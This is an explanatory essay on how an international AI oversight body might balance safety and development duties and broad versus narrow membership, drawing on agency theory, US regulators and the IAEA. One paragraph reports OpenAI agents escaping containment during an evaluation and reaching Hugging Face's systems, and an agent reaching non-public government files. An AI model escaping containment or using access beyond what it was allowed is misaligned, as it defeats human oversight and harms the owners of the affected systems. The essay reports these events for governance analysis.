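# Safety oversight, development goals and membership in an international AI body

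## What an international AI body would do and who would belong to it

An international AI body, as governments now discuss it, is an institution through which states would jointly oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies in a few countries build these models. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the idea to spring 2023, when three founders of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, called for a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon backed them. Governments have since taken up the idea. Most prominently, Finland and Norway called in September 2026 for UN members to explore such an institution.

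An international AI body could do two kinds of work. One is safety oversight, which means setting safety standards, testing systems, verifying compliance and responding to serious incidents. The other is development, which means helping countries obtain and use a technology through training, funding, equipment or access. An organisation with a legal duty both to promote a technology and to control its dangers has a dual mandate, and it is an open question whether one institution can do both well. A separate question is whether membership should be broad, with many varied states having a say in decisions, or limited to a club of the states that have the expertise and the industry.

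What an international AI body would do and who would belong to it are separate questions. Ten states with large AI industries could found a club that inspects its members' laboratories and also pays for data centres in poorer countries, while all 193 UN members could found an office that only records serious AI incidents. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would serve a development goal by distributing advanced AI to its members. The paper says the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends, or admit only states that accept safety rules.

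In negotiations, what the body would do affects who would join. A state without an AI industry has little reason to accept burdensome rules without getting something in return. Founders who want many members will therefore probably have to offer benefit-sharing, which means giving states access to a technology or its gains, often in exchange for accepting safety rules. Governments' own priorities also suggest this. The UN gathered more than 1,500 written submissions before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all member states in Geneva in July 2026. Governments ranked capacity building highest, while most other groups put AI safety first, according to People Matters' *'Every country has a seat at the table'*.

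### Seven tasks and what they demand

The table lists four safety tasks and three development tasks. The entries are rough judgements about the work itself, and a particular treaty could change any of them.

| Task | Expertise | Secrecy | Speed | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Engineers who know current models, and lawyers | Low | Months, often years in practice | The states that will adopt them |
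| Testing | Very scarce: people able to probe unreleased models | High | Days or weeks, before release | The developer and its home government |
| Verification | Inspectors, chip and data-centre specialists | Very high | Continuous, with visits at short notice | Every state that admits inspectors |
| Incident response | Security engineers on call | High until developers repair the flaw | Hours or days | All members, in advance |
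| Training | Teachers who know local institutions | Low | Years | The recipient state |
| Computing access | Data-centre operators, security staff | Moderate | Months | The supplier, its government and the recipient |
| Finance | Fund managers, development specialists | Low | Yearly budgets | Mainly the donors |

Wide membership helps standard-setting more than any other safety task, because standards achieve little where states ignore them. *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) also raises a concern about fairness, since standards reflect the assumptions of the people who write them and everyone else has to adapt. Developing countries already take part in some of this work. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has a study group that writes security standards, and 29 of the 42 national delegations at its June plenary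 came from World Bank client countries, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The group's work items on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, grew from eight to 25 in a year, but work items are not finished standards. Ho and colleagues warn that international standard-setting tends to be slow, and suggest that smaller groups of frontier states may have to deal with urgent risks first. Even a finished standard leaves open who must follow it, who inspects, and what the penalty is for a breach.

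Developers currently rate their own models before release. OpenAI, for example, grades its models against cybersecurity thresholds it calls High and Critical. Outsiders can check such ratings only if they can work closely with the models, and Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, has proposed giving evaluators access like that of employees. Without such access, an international body could do very little testing, even with 190 members.

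Verification means checking, without relying on trust, that a state or company does what it has agreed to do. Ho and colleagues order the options by how intrusive they are. States can report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. An international organisation can review whether national regulators do their job, roughly as aviation and money-laundering bodies do. Inspectors can also visit large data centres, somewhat as the IAEA visits nuclear sites. The more intrusive the method, the harder states are to persuade, because they fear that inspections will expose their secrets to adversaries.

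There is also a dispute about whether inspectors would have anything to inspect. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues that an agency modelled on the IAEA would fit AI badly, because nuclear energy needs reactors and fissile material, whereas data, algorithms and know-how are digital and much easier to obtain. Ho and colleagues argue that outsiders may be able to detect the training of the most advanced models because it takes so much computing power. They can both be right about different models. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so inspectors could monitor the most advanced models while losing the ability to monitor older capabilities.

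Incident response requires less institutional structure, but before anything goes wrong, each state must accept a duty to report incidents and know whom to call.

Training is the cheapest development task and the one that overlaps most with safety. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, argue that countries cannot implement safe AI governance without trained regulators, judges, auditors and incident responders. If they are right, a body that funds training also improves safety, at least where the trainees go on to supervise AI. A course on using chatbots in farming, for example, would not have this benefit.

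Computing access is harder because a general-purpose model that helps a hospital may also help an attacker, so wide distribution can spread dangerous capabilities. Ho and colleagues also doubt that access alone would do much for countries that lack infrastructure and skills. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites the ITU's count of 2.2 billion people who remain offline. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) objects that if the money and equipment come from the large technology companies, the programme may deepen the dependence it should reduce. This is less of a problem with finance, since a fund can let recipients choose their suppliers, but donors then tend to want control over how recipients spend the money.

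Because these demands differ so much, several writers doubt that one institution should do everything. The Carnegie Endowment expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions in which some tasks go to universal bodies and others to coalitions that share values, have the relevant capabilities or can move faster. It acknowledges that the drawbacks include gaps, duplicated work and states choosing whichever forum suits them. Nabil would give new AI work to existing UN agencies. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* favours several linked centres because a failure at one would not stop the rest.

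### Why frontier AI makes the choice hard

Few countries have the means to build frontier AI. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which relies largely on customs records. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the total at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, excluding smuggled chips, which make up roughly a third of China's computing power in Epoch AI's median estimate. A University of Oxford analysis, summarised in Bug's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, found data centres able to run or train AI in only 33 countries, and computing suited to training advanced models in 24.

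The effects reach much further than the hardware. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. According to Biometric Update, the UN's scientific panel on AI counted the incident among the clearest signs so far of how people could lose control of AI. The incident prompted much of the current debate. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics portal, though a review found that it had not reached sensitive personal data.

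One government's decisions about AI can also affect users in other countries. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, and no other government had a formal say in the decision. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every user for 18 days, Biometric Update reports.

AI also changes faster than most diplomacy. Global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate it would grow about 2.7-fold between the first Global Dialogue in July 2026 and the next in May 2027. Capability need not rise in step with computing capacity, but Ho and colleagues already observed in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were outdated and widely available.

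A technically effective body reaches correct judgements in time, which requires expert staff, access to AI systems and the authority to decide. Companies in the United States and China have most of the expert staff and control most of the access, and neither country's government signed the Finnish-Norwegian call. The case for broad membership is that people everywhere bear the consequences of AI, but a larger body takes longer to agree. Stokel-Walker reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva in July 2026 that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Nabil gives an example from a related field. When the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, a non-binding text, in 2023, five countries voted against it, including India and Russia, and eight abstained, including China.

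Ho and colleagues point out that a small club decides more easily but may find it harder to enlist other countries later. How much this difficulty matters depends on how soon countries outside the club can build dangerous systems.

### Who takes part now

The best-known count of participation comes from the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts who served in a personal capacity. In the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), they looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN:

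- the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20 (both 2019)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the declarations of the Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024) AI summits

Seven countries were party to all seven initiatives on the list, and 118 were party to none. The absent countries were mostly in the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, which differ widely in AI capacity and policy. By UN regional group, 48 of 54 African states took part in none, as did 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. All 29 states in the Western group took part in at least one.

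The finding that seven countries joined all seven initiatives deserves less weight than it usually gets. One of the initiatives is a G7 statement, and the seven countries are the members of the G7, so the choice of sample largely determined the result. The count of 118 countries that joined none is more reliable, because several of the other initiatives could have included more states. But it leaves out regional agreements and UN instruments such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 of UNESCO's member states at the time adopted.

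Since then the UN has created two of the bodies that the experts recommended, the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the panel's 40 members began a three-year term in February 2026 and that China's World AI Cooperation Organization started in July with 29 signatory countries. Interest in AI has also grown quickly, with 128 delegations speaking about it in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five in 2022, according to the debate's chair (*At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, The Straits Times, 2026).

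However, attendance is a weak measure of influence. The Global Dialogue lets states exchange experience and work towards common approaches, but it does not license or inspect anything. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reported that over 100 countries lacked a meaningful voice. Some of them fear that slowing AI development could shut them out. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Pakistan's government supported calls to slow frontier AI down, but warned in the same speech that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

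### Five questions for comparing international bodies

States have faced versions of this choice before, over nuclear energy, the ozone layer, aviation, financial crime and pandemics. These cases differ in so many ways that comparing them requires asking the same questions about each one.

1. **Who belongs, and who votes?** A long list of members can hide a narrow circle of power. Some organisations have reserved seats, places on a governing board that the rules keep for states with technical or industrial weight.
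2. **Who does the technical work?** Permanent staff, experts on loan from governments and outside contractors have different loyalties and different access. A universal organisation may still leave its hardest judgements to a few dozen specialists.
3. **How does the body split its money between safety and development?** The source of the money matters as well as the share, since governments can withdraw voluntary contributions more easily than regular dues.
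4. **How long does a decision take?** The useful interval runs from the first proposal to the day a rule takes effect. Emergency decisions need a separate clock.
5. **What happened to safety as a result?** This turns on depth: how far an agreement makes states or companies do what they would not have done anyway. Compliance figures alone cannot establish it, because governments readily comply with rules that ask for nothing new. The evidence has to include some estimate of what they would have done without the agreement, and for most international bodies that estimate is rough.

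## What is known in general about mixed mandates and wide membership

Research on organisations with conflicting jobs and on treaties with many members predates the debate about AI. Most of the research on mixed mandates concerns American government agencies, so it applies only partly to an international body. The research on membership deals mainly with trade and environmental treaties.

### The multitask problem

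In economic models of delegation, a principal gives a job to an agent. The principal can rarely observe how hard the agent works, so it ties rewards to visible results. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when the agent has several tasks and some produce more visible results than others. Its first example is teachers. If a school pays them by test scores, they have a reason to concentrate on the basic skills in the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Critics of test-based pay prefer a fixed salary, and the model can identify the conditions under which a fixed salary is better.

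In the model, the agent decides how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost C. The principal gains a benefit B from that effort but sees only signals of it, and each signal contains random error. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a rate α for every unit of each signal. For two tasks with unrelated errors, the combined gain of principal and agent is

B − C − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

Here r measures how much the agent dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance of the error in a signal. The last term is the cost of making the agent's pay depend partly on luck. A very noisy signal makes that cost high, so the principal does better with a low pay rate on it. The agent, who chooses effort to maximise pay minus the personal cost of effort, then has little reason to work on the task that signal measures.

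The problem is worse if the burden on the agent depends only on total effort, because paying more for the measurable task then draws effort away from the unmeasurable one. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for every task that competes with it, and that sometimes a flat wage is best. They also find that the employer can partly solve the problem by putting the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and giving the rest to someone else. This helps even when the two workers have identical abilities.

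The staff of an international AI body would be in much the same position as the teachers. They could count the regulators they had trained and the data centres they had paid for, but nobody could count the accidents they had prevented. They could also count inspections, but that would give them a reason to carry out many easy inspections and avoid the few difficult ones.

Public agencies do not work on commission, so the theory needs some adapting. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, points out that legislators and presidents can still reward and punish agencies through means such as budgets, hostile hearings, wider or narrower powers and the dismissal of appointed officials. These tools are blunt and take up a lot of politicians' time. Biber nonetheless expects agencies to neglect what he calls secondary goals, which outsiders cannot easily measure and which interfere with the agency's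 main work. Even officials who fully share the legislature's aims will neglect these goals because they have to show results, so the neglect does not require corruption or capture by industry.

His main example is the US Forest Service, which has to supply timber and protect land. There was evidence that as timber grew more valuable, the Service increasingly reopened areas it had closed to logging. Partly in response, Congress passed the Wilderness Act of 1964 and gave only itself the power to create or abolish wilderness areas.

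Biber treats Congress as the only principal to keep the analysis manageable, but an international body answers to dozens of governments that want different things from it. If those governments still rank capacity building above safety, as they did before the UN's Global Dialogue, many members of a body with both duties would ask for capacity building, which is also the easiest work to count. Safety would then be the secondary goal in Biber's sense.

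### Three American agencies

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Through the 1960s and early 1970s, critics complained that its safety programmes were not rigorous enough to prevent a disaster. In 1974 Congress split the AEC, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion and research to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The complaints fit the multitask theory well, since a new reactor is easy to see and an avoided meltdown is not. The split's effect on safety is much harder to judge. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, under the new commission, but one accident is little evidence of how the AEC would have done.

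Congress made a smaller change at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 1996, the year a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board, Congress cut back the agency's duty to promote aviation, but did not remove it altogether or create a second agency. Biber quotes the federal code of 2000, which still required the FAA's head to encourage "the development of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce". In 2009, Biber still listed the FAA among the agencies that have to balance growth against safety. The case shows that legislators can change the order of priorities without reorganising an agency, but such a small change of wording is a poor test of whether a dual mandate does harm.

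The Minerals Management Service (MMS) comes closest to the pattern the theory describes. The US Department of the Interior created it in 1982 to sell offshore leases, collect the government's revenue from oil and gas, and regulate drilling safety. The revenue came in dollars and grew with production, which strict safety rules could slow. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. About a month later the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and would be broken up. The department moved revenue collection to a separate office in October 2010 and placed safety and leasing in two new bureaus a year later.

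The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) observes that, judging by the break-up of the MMS, the federal government appears to have believed separate agencies would have made the spill less likely. But the department reached that view within weeks, while oil was still flowing. *Why Agencies Fail*, a commentary on an interview with the former head of the MMS's Gulf office, argues instead that the agency hurried permits through because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to. If that is right, a separate safety bureau would have faced pressure from the same politicians, and the break-up dealt with only part of the problem.

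Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and they are not a representative sample. Governments tend to reorganise agencies after a failure or a long run of complaints, so the sample leaves out agencies that combined two jobs without trouble. A reorganisation also does not prove that the old structure was to blame. Carrigan notes in *Structured to Fail?* that it may show only that policymakers blamed the structure, or that they wanted a visible response to public anger.

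### What splitting an agency can cost

Carrigan avoids this selection problem by comparing a large set of US agencies, and adds a detailed history of the MMS. He finds that regulators with major additional duties generally perform worse than both agencies that only regulate and agencies that do little or no regulation. This is partly because employees with several goals find it hard to see how their work serves the organisation. The study is the best available evidence against dual mandates, but it compares existing agencies, and legislatures may give dual mandates to agencies whose work is already difficult.

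Carrigan argues, however, that splitting an agency is not always the remedy. Two goals can conflict even when the daily tasks that serve them support each other. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets monetary policy and also supervises banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics argued that it had neglected supervision and might go easy on struggling banks to hide its own mistakes in monetary policy. Its defenders, including Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker, who had both chaired it, replied that supervising banks gave it information it needed for monetary policy and emergency lending. If the defenders are right, moving supervision to a separate agency would remove the conflict of interest, but the Federal Reserve would lose that information.

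One compromise is to keep a single agency but separate its functions internally, with separate divisions, separate staff or offices in different cities. Carrigan finds that this makes each division's purpose clearer but obstructs the cooperation that justified having one agency. He thinks this explains why regulators with several duties still do worse after he accounts for confusion over goals. He describes a cycle in which governments combine functions, break up the agency after a failure, and later recombine the functions.

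Like Carrigan, Biber thinks splitting an agency is useful only in limited circumstances, because many goals depend on each other. He writes that it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land, since somebody would have to coordinate them and would then face the original problem. The two differ more over which goal loses. Biber expects it to be the one that is hard to measure and interferes with the others. Carrigan holds that regulation need not lose, because political and public pressure can push an agency either way. An AI body might therefore take safety very seriously in the year after a major incident and much less so five years later. Biber's theory offers a reason to expect that decline, since there is nothing to count in a quiet period.

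For AI, whether development work and safety oversight help each other depends on the kind of development work. People who train a country's regulators also learn where its supervision is weak, so there is a good case for keeping this work close to safety oversight. The multitask argument for separation is much stronger for computing access, because staff whose success depends on how many countries receive powerful systems will find it awkward if their colleagues advise against a delivery.

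A neglected goal can be protected without full separation. When Congress reformed financial regulation in 2010, it left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve but created a vice chairman responsible for it. It moved consumer protection to a new bureau that is formally part of the Federal Reserve, though the president appoints its director and the Federal Reserve's board cannot review its rules or its budget. Biber describes further options in which a second agency monitors the first. The second agency may only comment on the first one's decisions, or it may be able to block them, as the US Fish and Wildlife Service can do to protect endangered species. The power to block leads to more compliance, but also to more litigation and delay.

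Another method is to change who works at an agency. Since 1970 American agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. They hired biologists and other specialists for these studies, and the new staff sometimes changed the outlook of organisations made up mostly of engineers or foresters. Biber warns that agencies can also place these specialists where they have no influence, or contract the studies out.

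International organisations are harder to divide than these agencies. Congress could divide the AEC with a single statute, but the members of an international body usually have to renegotiate its founding treaty, and any state that benefits from the existing arrangement can hold out. The IAEA, for instance, has combined promotion and control since the 1950s. Founders of an international body therefore have more reason than a national legislature to get the division of tasks right at the start.

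### Does wide membership make agreements weaker?

Many scholars of international relations used to assume that an agreement could not be both broad and deep. On that basis, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, advised states that want deep cooperation to begin with a small group of committed members and admit others later, as they become willing to accept demanding rules. Large organisations that started small would then tend to be deeper than those that started large.

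Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the reasoning with eleven states that pollute the same body of water. He orders them from the state that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. The members vote on a single limit, and under majority rule the state in the middle sets it. That is the sixth state if all eleven join, but the third if only the five that want the least pollution join, so the smaller group's limit is much stricter. The usual historical example is the European Community, which began with six states partly because some other European governments did not want to integrate their economies as far.

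This does not yet prove that a smaller group is better, because the smaller group gives up any cooperation from the six states outside it. Gilligan's more basic objection is to the single limit. In the model of Downs and his colleagues, every member has to adopt the same policy, so each reluctant newcomer pulls the common level towards its own preference. Real treaties often set different levels for different members, as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did with its emission targets. A single limit would also allow the cleanest states to pollute more than they did before and still comply.

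Gilligan replaces the vote with bargaining. One state proposes a list of members and a separate duty for each. The agreement takes effect if every invited state accepts, and otherwise another proposer may try. Each state would like to keep polluting somewhat while all the others stop, so each will give up some of its own pollution in return for cuts by the others. Under these conditions, a reluctant state can join with a light duty without anyone else having to relax theirs. The trade-off between breadth and depth disappears, and a broader agreement can even be deeper than a narrow one.

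He supports this with postwar history. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that governed world trade before the World Trade Organization, began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60% of the market economies of the time. Its founders did not try to keep out protectionist states, and India, one of the most protectionist countries in the world, joined in 1948.

How far this helps with AI depends on which duties can differ. A state without frontier developers could promise only to report incidents and keep stolen models off its networks, while states with such developers accept testing and inspections. This would not loosen anyone's rules. Letting two states with large AI industries apply different standards to similar models would be riskier, because developers could move work to the more lenient state. Gilligan himself accepts that some policies have to be uniform, and gives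 the European single currency as an example.

Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, point out that a single deal for all states wastes incentives, because it offers the same terms to states that find compliance easy and states that find it difficult. Separate deals avoid this waste but require governments to negotiate many agreements. Two or three categories of membership might be a workable compromise for an AI body, whereas negotiating 190 individual agreements would take years.

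Another difficulty is free riding. Gilligan chose to model treaties whose benefits also reach outsiders, which he regards as the harder case. Cleaner water, for example, benefits a state on the shore whether or not it signed the treaty. Protection against a dangerous AI system also reaches non-members, so a government may prefer to stay out and let others bear the burden. But members can withhold computing access and training from non-members, so sharing these benefits can attract states that would not join for safety oversight alone.

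In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) statistically analysed more than 200 global environmental treaties concluded since 1950. They argue that a treaty's depth has several parts, including how specific its obligations are and whether anyone monitors or enforces them, and that each part may affect participation differently. They find that specific obligations reduce participation, while monitoring and enforcement do not. Provisions for assistance to members increase participation substantially, and mechanisms for settling disputes tend to increase it too. They conclude that negotiators do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more states to join.

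That is encouraging for supporters of a broad AI body, but the finding on monitoring may not apply to AI. Inspections of AI laboratories could easily reveal military or commercial secrets, which environmental monitoring rarely does. Negotiators also choose treaty provisions with likely members in mind. They may leave out strict monitoring whenever an important state objects, in which case the treaties that include it are those where no important state objected. The difference between fields matters less for the finding on assistance, because countries want money and equipment in almost any field.

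Another weakness is that a treaty's text can differ from what states do. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, separates depth on paper from depth in practice, which it measures by how much joint membership increases trade between countries. Safety depends on depth in practice, which is harder to measure than depth on paper. The study also reports that the few earlier comparisons across agreements found little support for a trade-off between depth and wide membership.

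Downs and his colleagues may still be partly right about new organisations. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off appears in a group's first trade agreement, because a large group has varied preferences, but should not appear in follow-up agreements. An AI treaty would be a first agreement for nearly everyone involved.

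Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied these arguments to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They used the history of other international regimes to compare one central organisation with a collection of smaller ones. They argued that a central body would have more political weight and work more efficiently, but could be slow and brittle and would have trouble combining strict rules with wide participation. They thought a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be worthwhile, but a badly designed one that governments could not easily change might be worse than fragmentation. They were writing about AI in general, but for frontier AI the conflict between strict rules and wide participation depends mostly on a few states, as a small calculation can show.

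### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that four states carry out all frontier AI development and each has a maximum strictness it will accept, on a scale from 0 to 10. State A does 60% of the development and accepts up to 4. State B does 30% and accepts up to 3. States C and D do 5% each and accept up to 8 and 9. If every member must consent to one common rule, the least willing member determines how strict it is. A rough score for the rule is its strictness multiplied by the share of development it covers.

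| Arrangement | Strictness | Share covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, one rule | 3 | 100% | 3.0 |
| C and D only | 8 | 10% | 0.8 |
| A and B only | 3 | 90% | 2.7 |
| A, C and D | 4 | 70% | 2.8 |
| All four, after a side payment to B | 4 | 100% | 4.0 |
| All four, each at its own maximum | 3 to 9 | 100% | 4.15 |

Which states join matters more than how many. The club of A and B has the same number of members as the club of C and D, but scores more than three times as high. C and D can write good rules for each other without much effect on the world, and adding them to the club of A and B raises its score only from 2.7 to 3.0.

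Leaving out the reluctant State B, as Downs and his colleagues might suggest, makes the rule stricter but leaves 30% of development outside it, and the score falls slightly below that of the full group. If B had less than 25% of development, and the others had the rest, the group would score higher without it. An AI treaty could probably begin without a reluctant state that has few developers, but not without the United States, and it would lose a good deal without China.

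The best result under a common rule comes from a side payment, meaning money or some other benefit that one state receives for accepting a stricter rule. Moving B from 3 to 4 raises the standard for the whole group, because B was the member keeping it low. The same payment to D would achieve nothing. The Montreal Protocol used such payments on a large scale. The last row follows Gilligan's approach of giving each state its own duty. It scores highest without any payments, provided that C and D agree to rules twice as strict as A's and that developers do not move to B.

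The score treats 90% coverage as nine-tenths of the benefit, although a single developer outside the rules could cause an accident that harms everyone. It assumes that each state will keep its promise, and it leaves out what the side payment costs and who pays it. It also gives no weight to whether people who had no part in writing a rule see it as legitimate. A fifth state with no frontier development would add nothing to any row of the table, and the same is true of nearly all of the UN's 193 members.

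As computing costs fall, some states that now only use the technology may become able to build dangerous systems themselves. A club of A and B would then have to ask them to accept rules that it wrote without them.

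## The IAEA's two tasks of spreading nuclear technology and policing it

In the early 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union were in roughly the position of States A and B in that example. They led the world in a dangerous technology and expected other countries to acquire it in time. On 8 December 1953 the American president, Dwight Eisenhower, proposed a new international agency in his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly. Governments with nuclear programmes would give the agency part of their uranium and fissile material, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. Eisenhower also hoped these transfers would shrink the stock available for weapons.

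During the negotiations, the arms-control part of the plan became less prominent and the promise of peaceful technology became more so. Elisabeth Roehrlich traces this change in *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), a history of the IAEA based partly on newly opened records in the agency's archive. According to the historians discussing the book in *Roundtable Review 15-24* (Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024), Roehrlich shows that technical help was what attracted governments to the agency, and that inspections put them off. Developing countries criticised inspections as discriminatory, and industrial countries feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets.

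### Promotion and control in the Statute

Governments signed the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, in October 1956, and it took effect in 1957. Article II gives the agency two duties. It must seek to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, so far as it is able, that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. The second duty is much narrower, because it covers only assistance that the agency provides, arranges or supervises. Under the Statute, the agency could inspect other nuclear activities only if the states concerned asked it to.

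The drafters connected the two duties in the procedure for assistance projects. A government that wants help with a project such as a reactor sends a request to the agency's Board of Governors. The agency may send experts to examine the plan. The Board then considers whether the project is feasible and safe, whether the government could get the equipment elsewhere, and what poorer regions need. If the Board approves, the government signs an agreement promising not to use the help for military purposes and accepting safeguards, the IAEA's checks for diversion of nuclear material to weapons. If the government breaks the agreement and does not correct the violation, the Board can suspend the assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment.

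Safeguards therefore began as a condition attached to aid. The IAEA's Statute also forbids the agency to attach political, economic or military conditions that are incompatible with the Statute. A recipient has to accept inspection, but other members cannot demand that it change its foreign policy. This protects developing countries from pressure by the large donors. It also means that the agency cannot easily refuse a government merely because powerful members distrust it, which later caused trouble.

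The IAEA got going much faster on promoting nuclear technology than on policing its use. The agency hired its first inspector two years after its founding and carried out its first safeguards inspection in 1962, according to *Inspectors for Peace*, the Arms Control Association's review of Roehrlich's book. If an AI body followed the same sequence, its members would receive computing access or advanced models for several years before anyone checked how they used them.

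### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), signed from 1968 and in force since 1970, extended inspections far beyond the agency's own projects. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Two of the treaty's articles deal with inspection and access.

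Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to reach an agreement with the IAEA that puts all nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards. It also bars members from exporting such material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. Article IV affirms the right of all members to peaceful nuclear energy, so long as they keep their promises about weapons. It commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing countries. Article III refers to Article IV and requires that inspections not hamper the economic or technological development of the states that admit them.

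The two sides of this bargain depend on each other, but Article III is more precise than Article IV. Article III specifies what material a government must declare, while Article IV sets no sum of money, no deadline and no list of technology that suppliers must share. Article IV also does not require the IAEA to provide the help, so exporting states can claim to meet their duty through ordinary trade. In Article VI, the nuclear-weapon states also promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and many other members think they have not kept that promise.

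Roehrlich argues that the dual mandate looks contradictory but was essential to the agency's success. In Rentetzi and colleagues' account of the argument, the offer of technology attracted a broad and varied membership, which gave inspectors a much wider reach than a club of nuclear powers could have had. Almost all states without nuclear weapons stayed in the IAEA to take part in civilian cooperation. The technical work also gave scientists and diplomats from hostile states something to cooperate on during the Cold War. The Wilson Center's summary of Roehrlich's book, *Inspectors for Peace*, describes the dual mandate as pivotal to the agency's legitimacy.

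This explains well why states joined and stayed, but it is harder to show that they would have refused inspections without the agency's technology. Many had other reasons to accept them, such as pressure from a superpower ally or the wish to see a neighbour inspected too. The export rule in Article III also required governments that wanted to buy a reactor from an NPT member to accept safeguards, regardless of the value of the IAEA's own aid. The bargain as a whole may have been necessary even if the agency's assistance was only a small part of it.

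The arrangement also made policing harder. From the 1970s, as the superpowers lost interest in development and concentrated on non-proliferation, developing countries formed a powerful bloc in the agency's policy-making bodies. Rentetzi and colleagues report that this bloc repeatedly resisted stronger safeguards while demanding more access to nuclear technology. If a body attracts members with benefits, those members can use their votes to ask for more benefits in return for each new safety measure.

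Roehrlich's argument also covers only the danger of weapons, which safeguards address. The IAEA was much weaker on nuclear safety, which is about accidents. Its early attempts to set binding safety rules failed because governments regarded health and safety as their own business. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the agency tried to reassure the public about nuclear power, and critics accused it of favouring the industry over public health. It responded by making its promotional work less visible. Few states were then willing to let it review their reactors. Rentetzi and colleagues include a complaint that the book says little about the conflict between promotion and accident prevention. This conflict may be more relevant to AI than the one between promotion and safeguards, since safety oversight would have to deal with accidents at companies as well as misuse by states.

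### Who pays for inspections and who pays for assistance

The Statute set up separate sources of money for the agency's two kinds of work. Each year the Board proposes a budget, and the General Conference, in which every member has one vote, approves it by a two-thirds majority. Staff, meetings, project preparation and safeguards count as administrative expenses. The Board divides these among all members as assessed contributions, using a scale modelled on the one for UN dues, so richer countries pay more. A member that falls two years behind on its payments can lose its vote.

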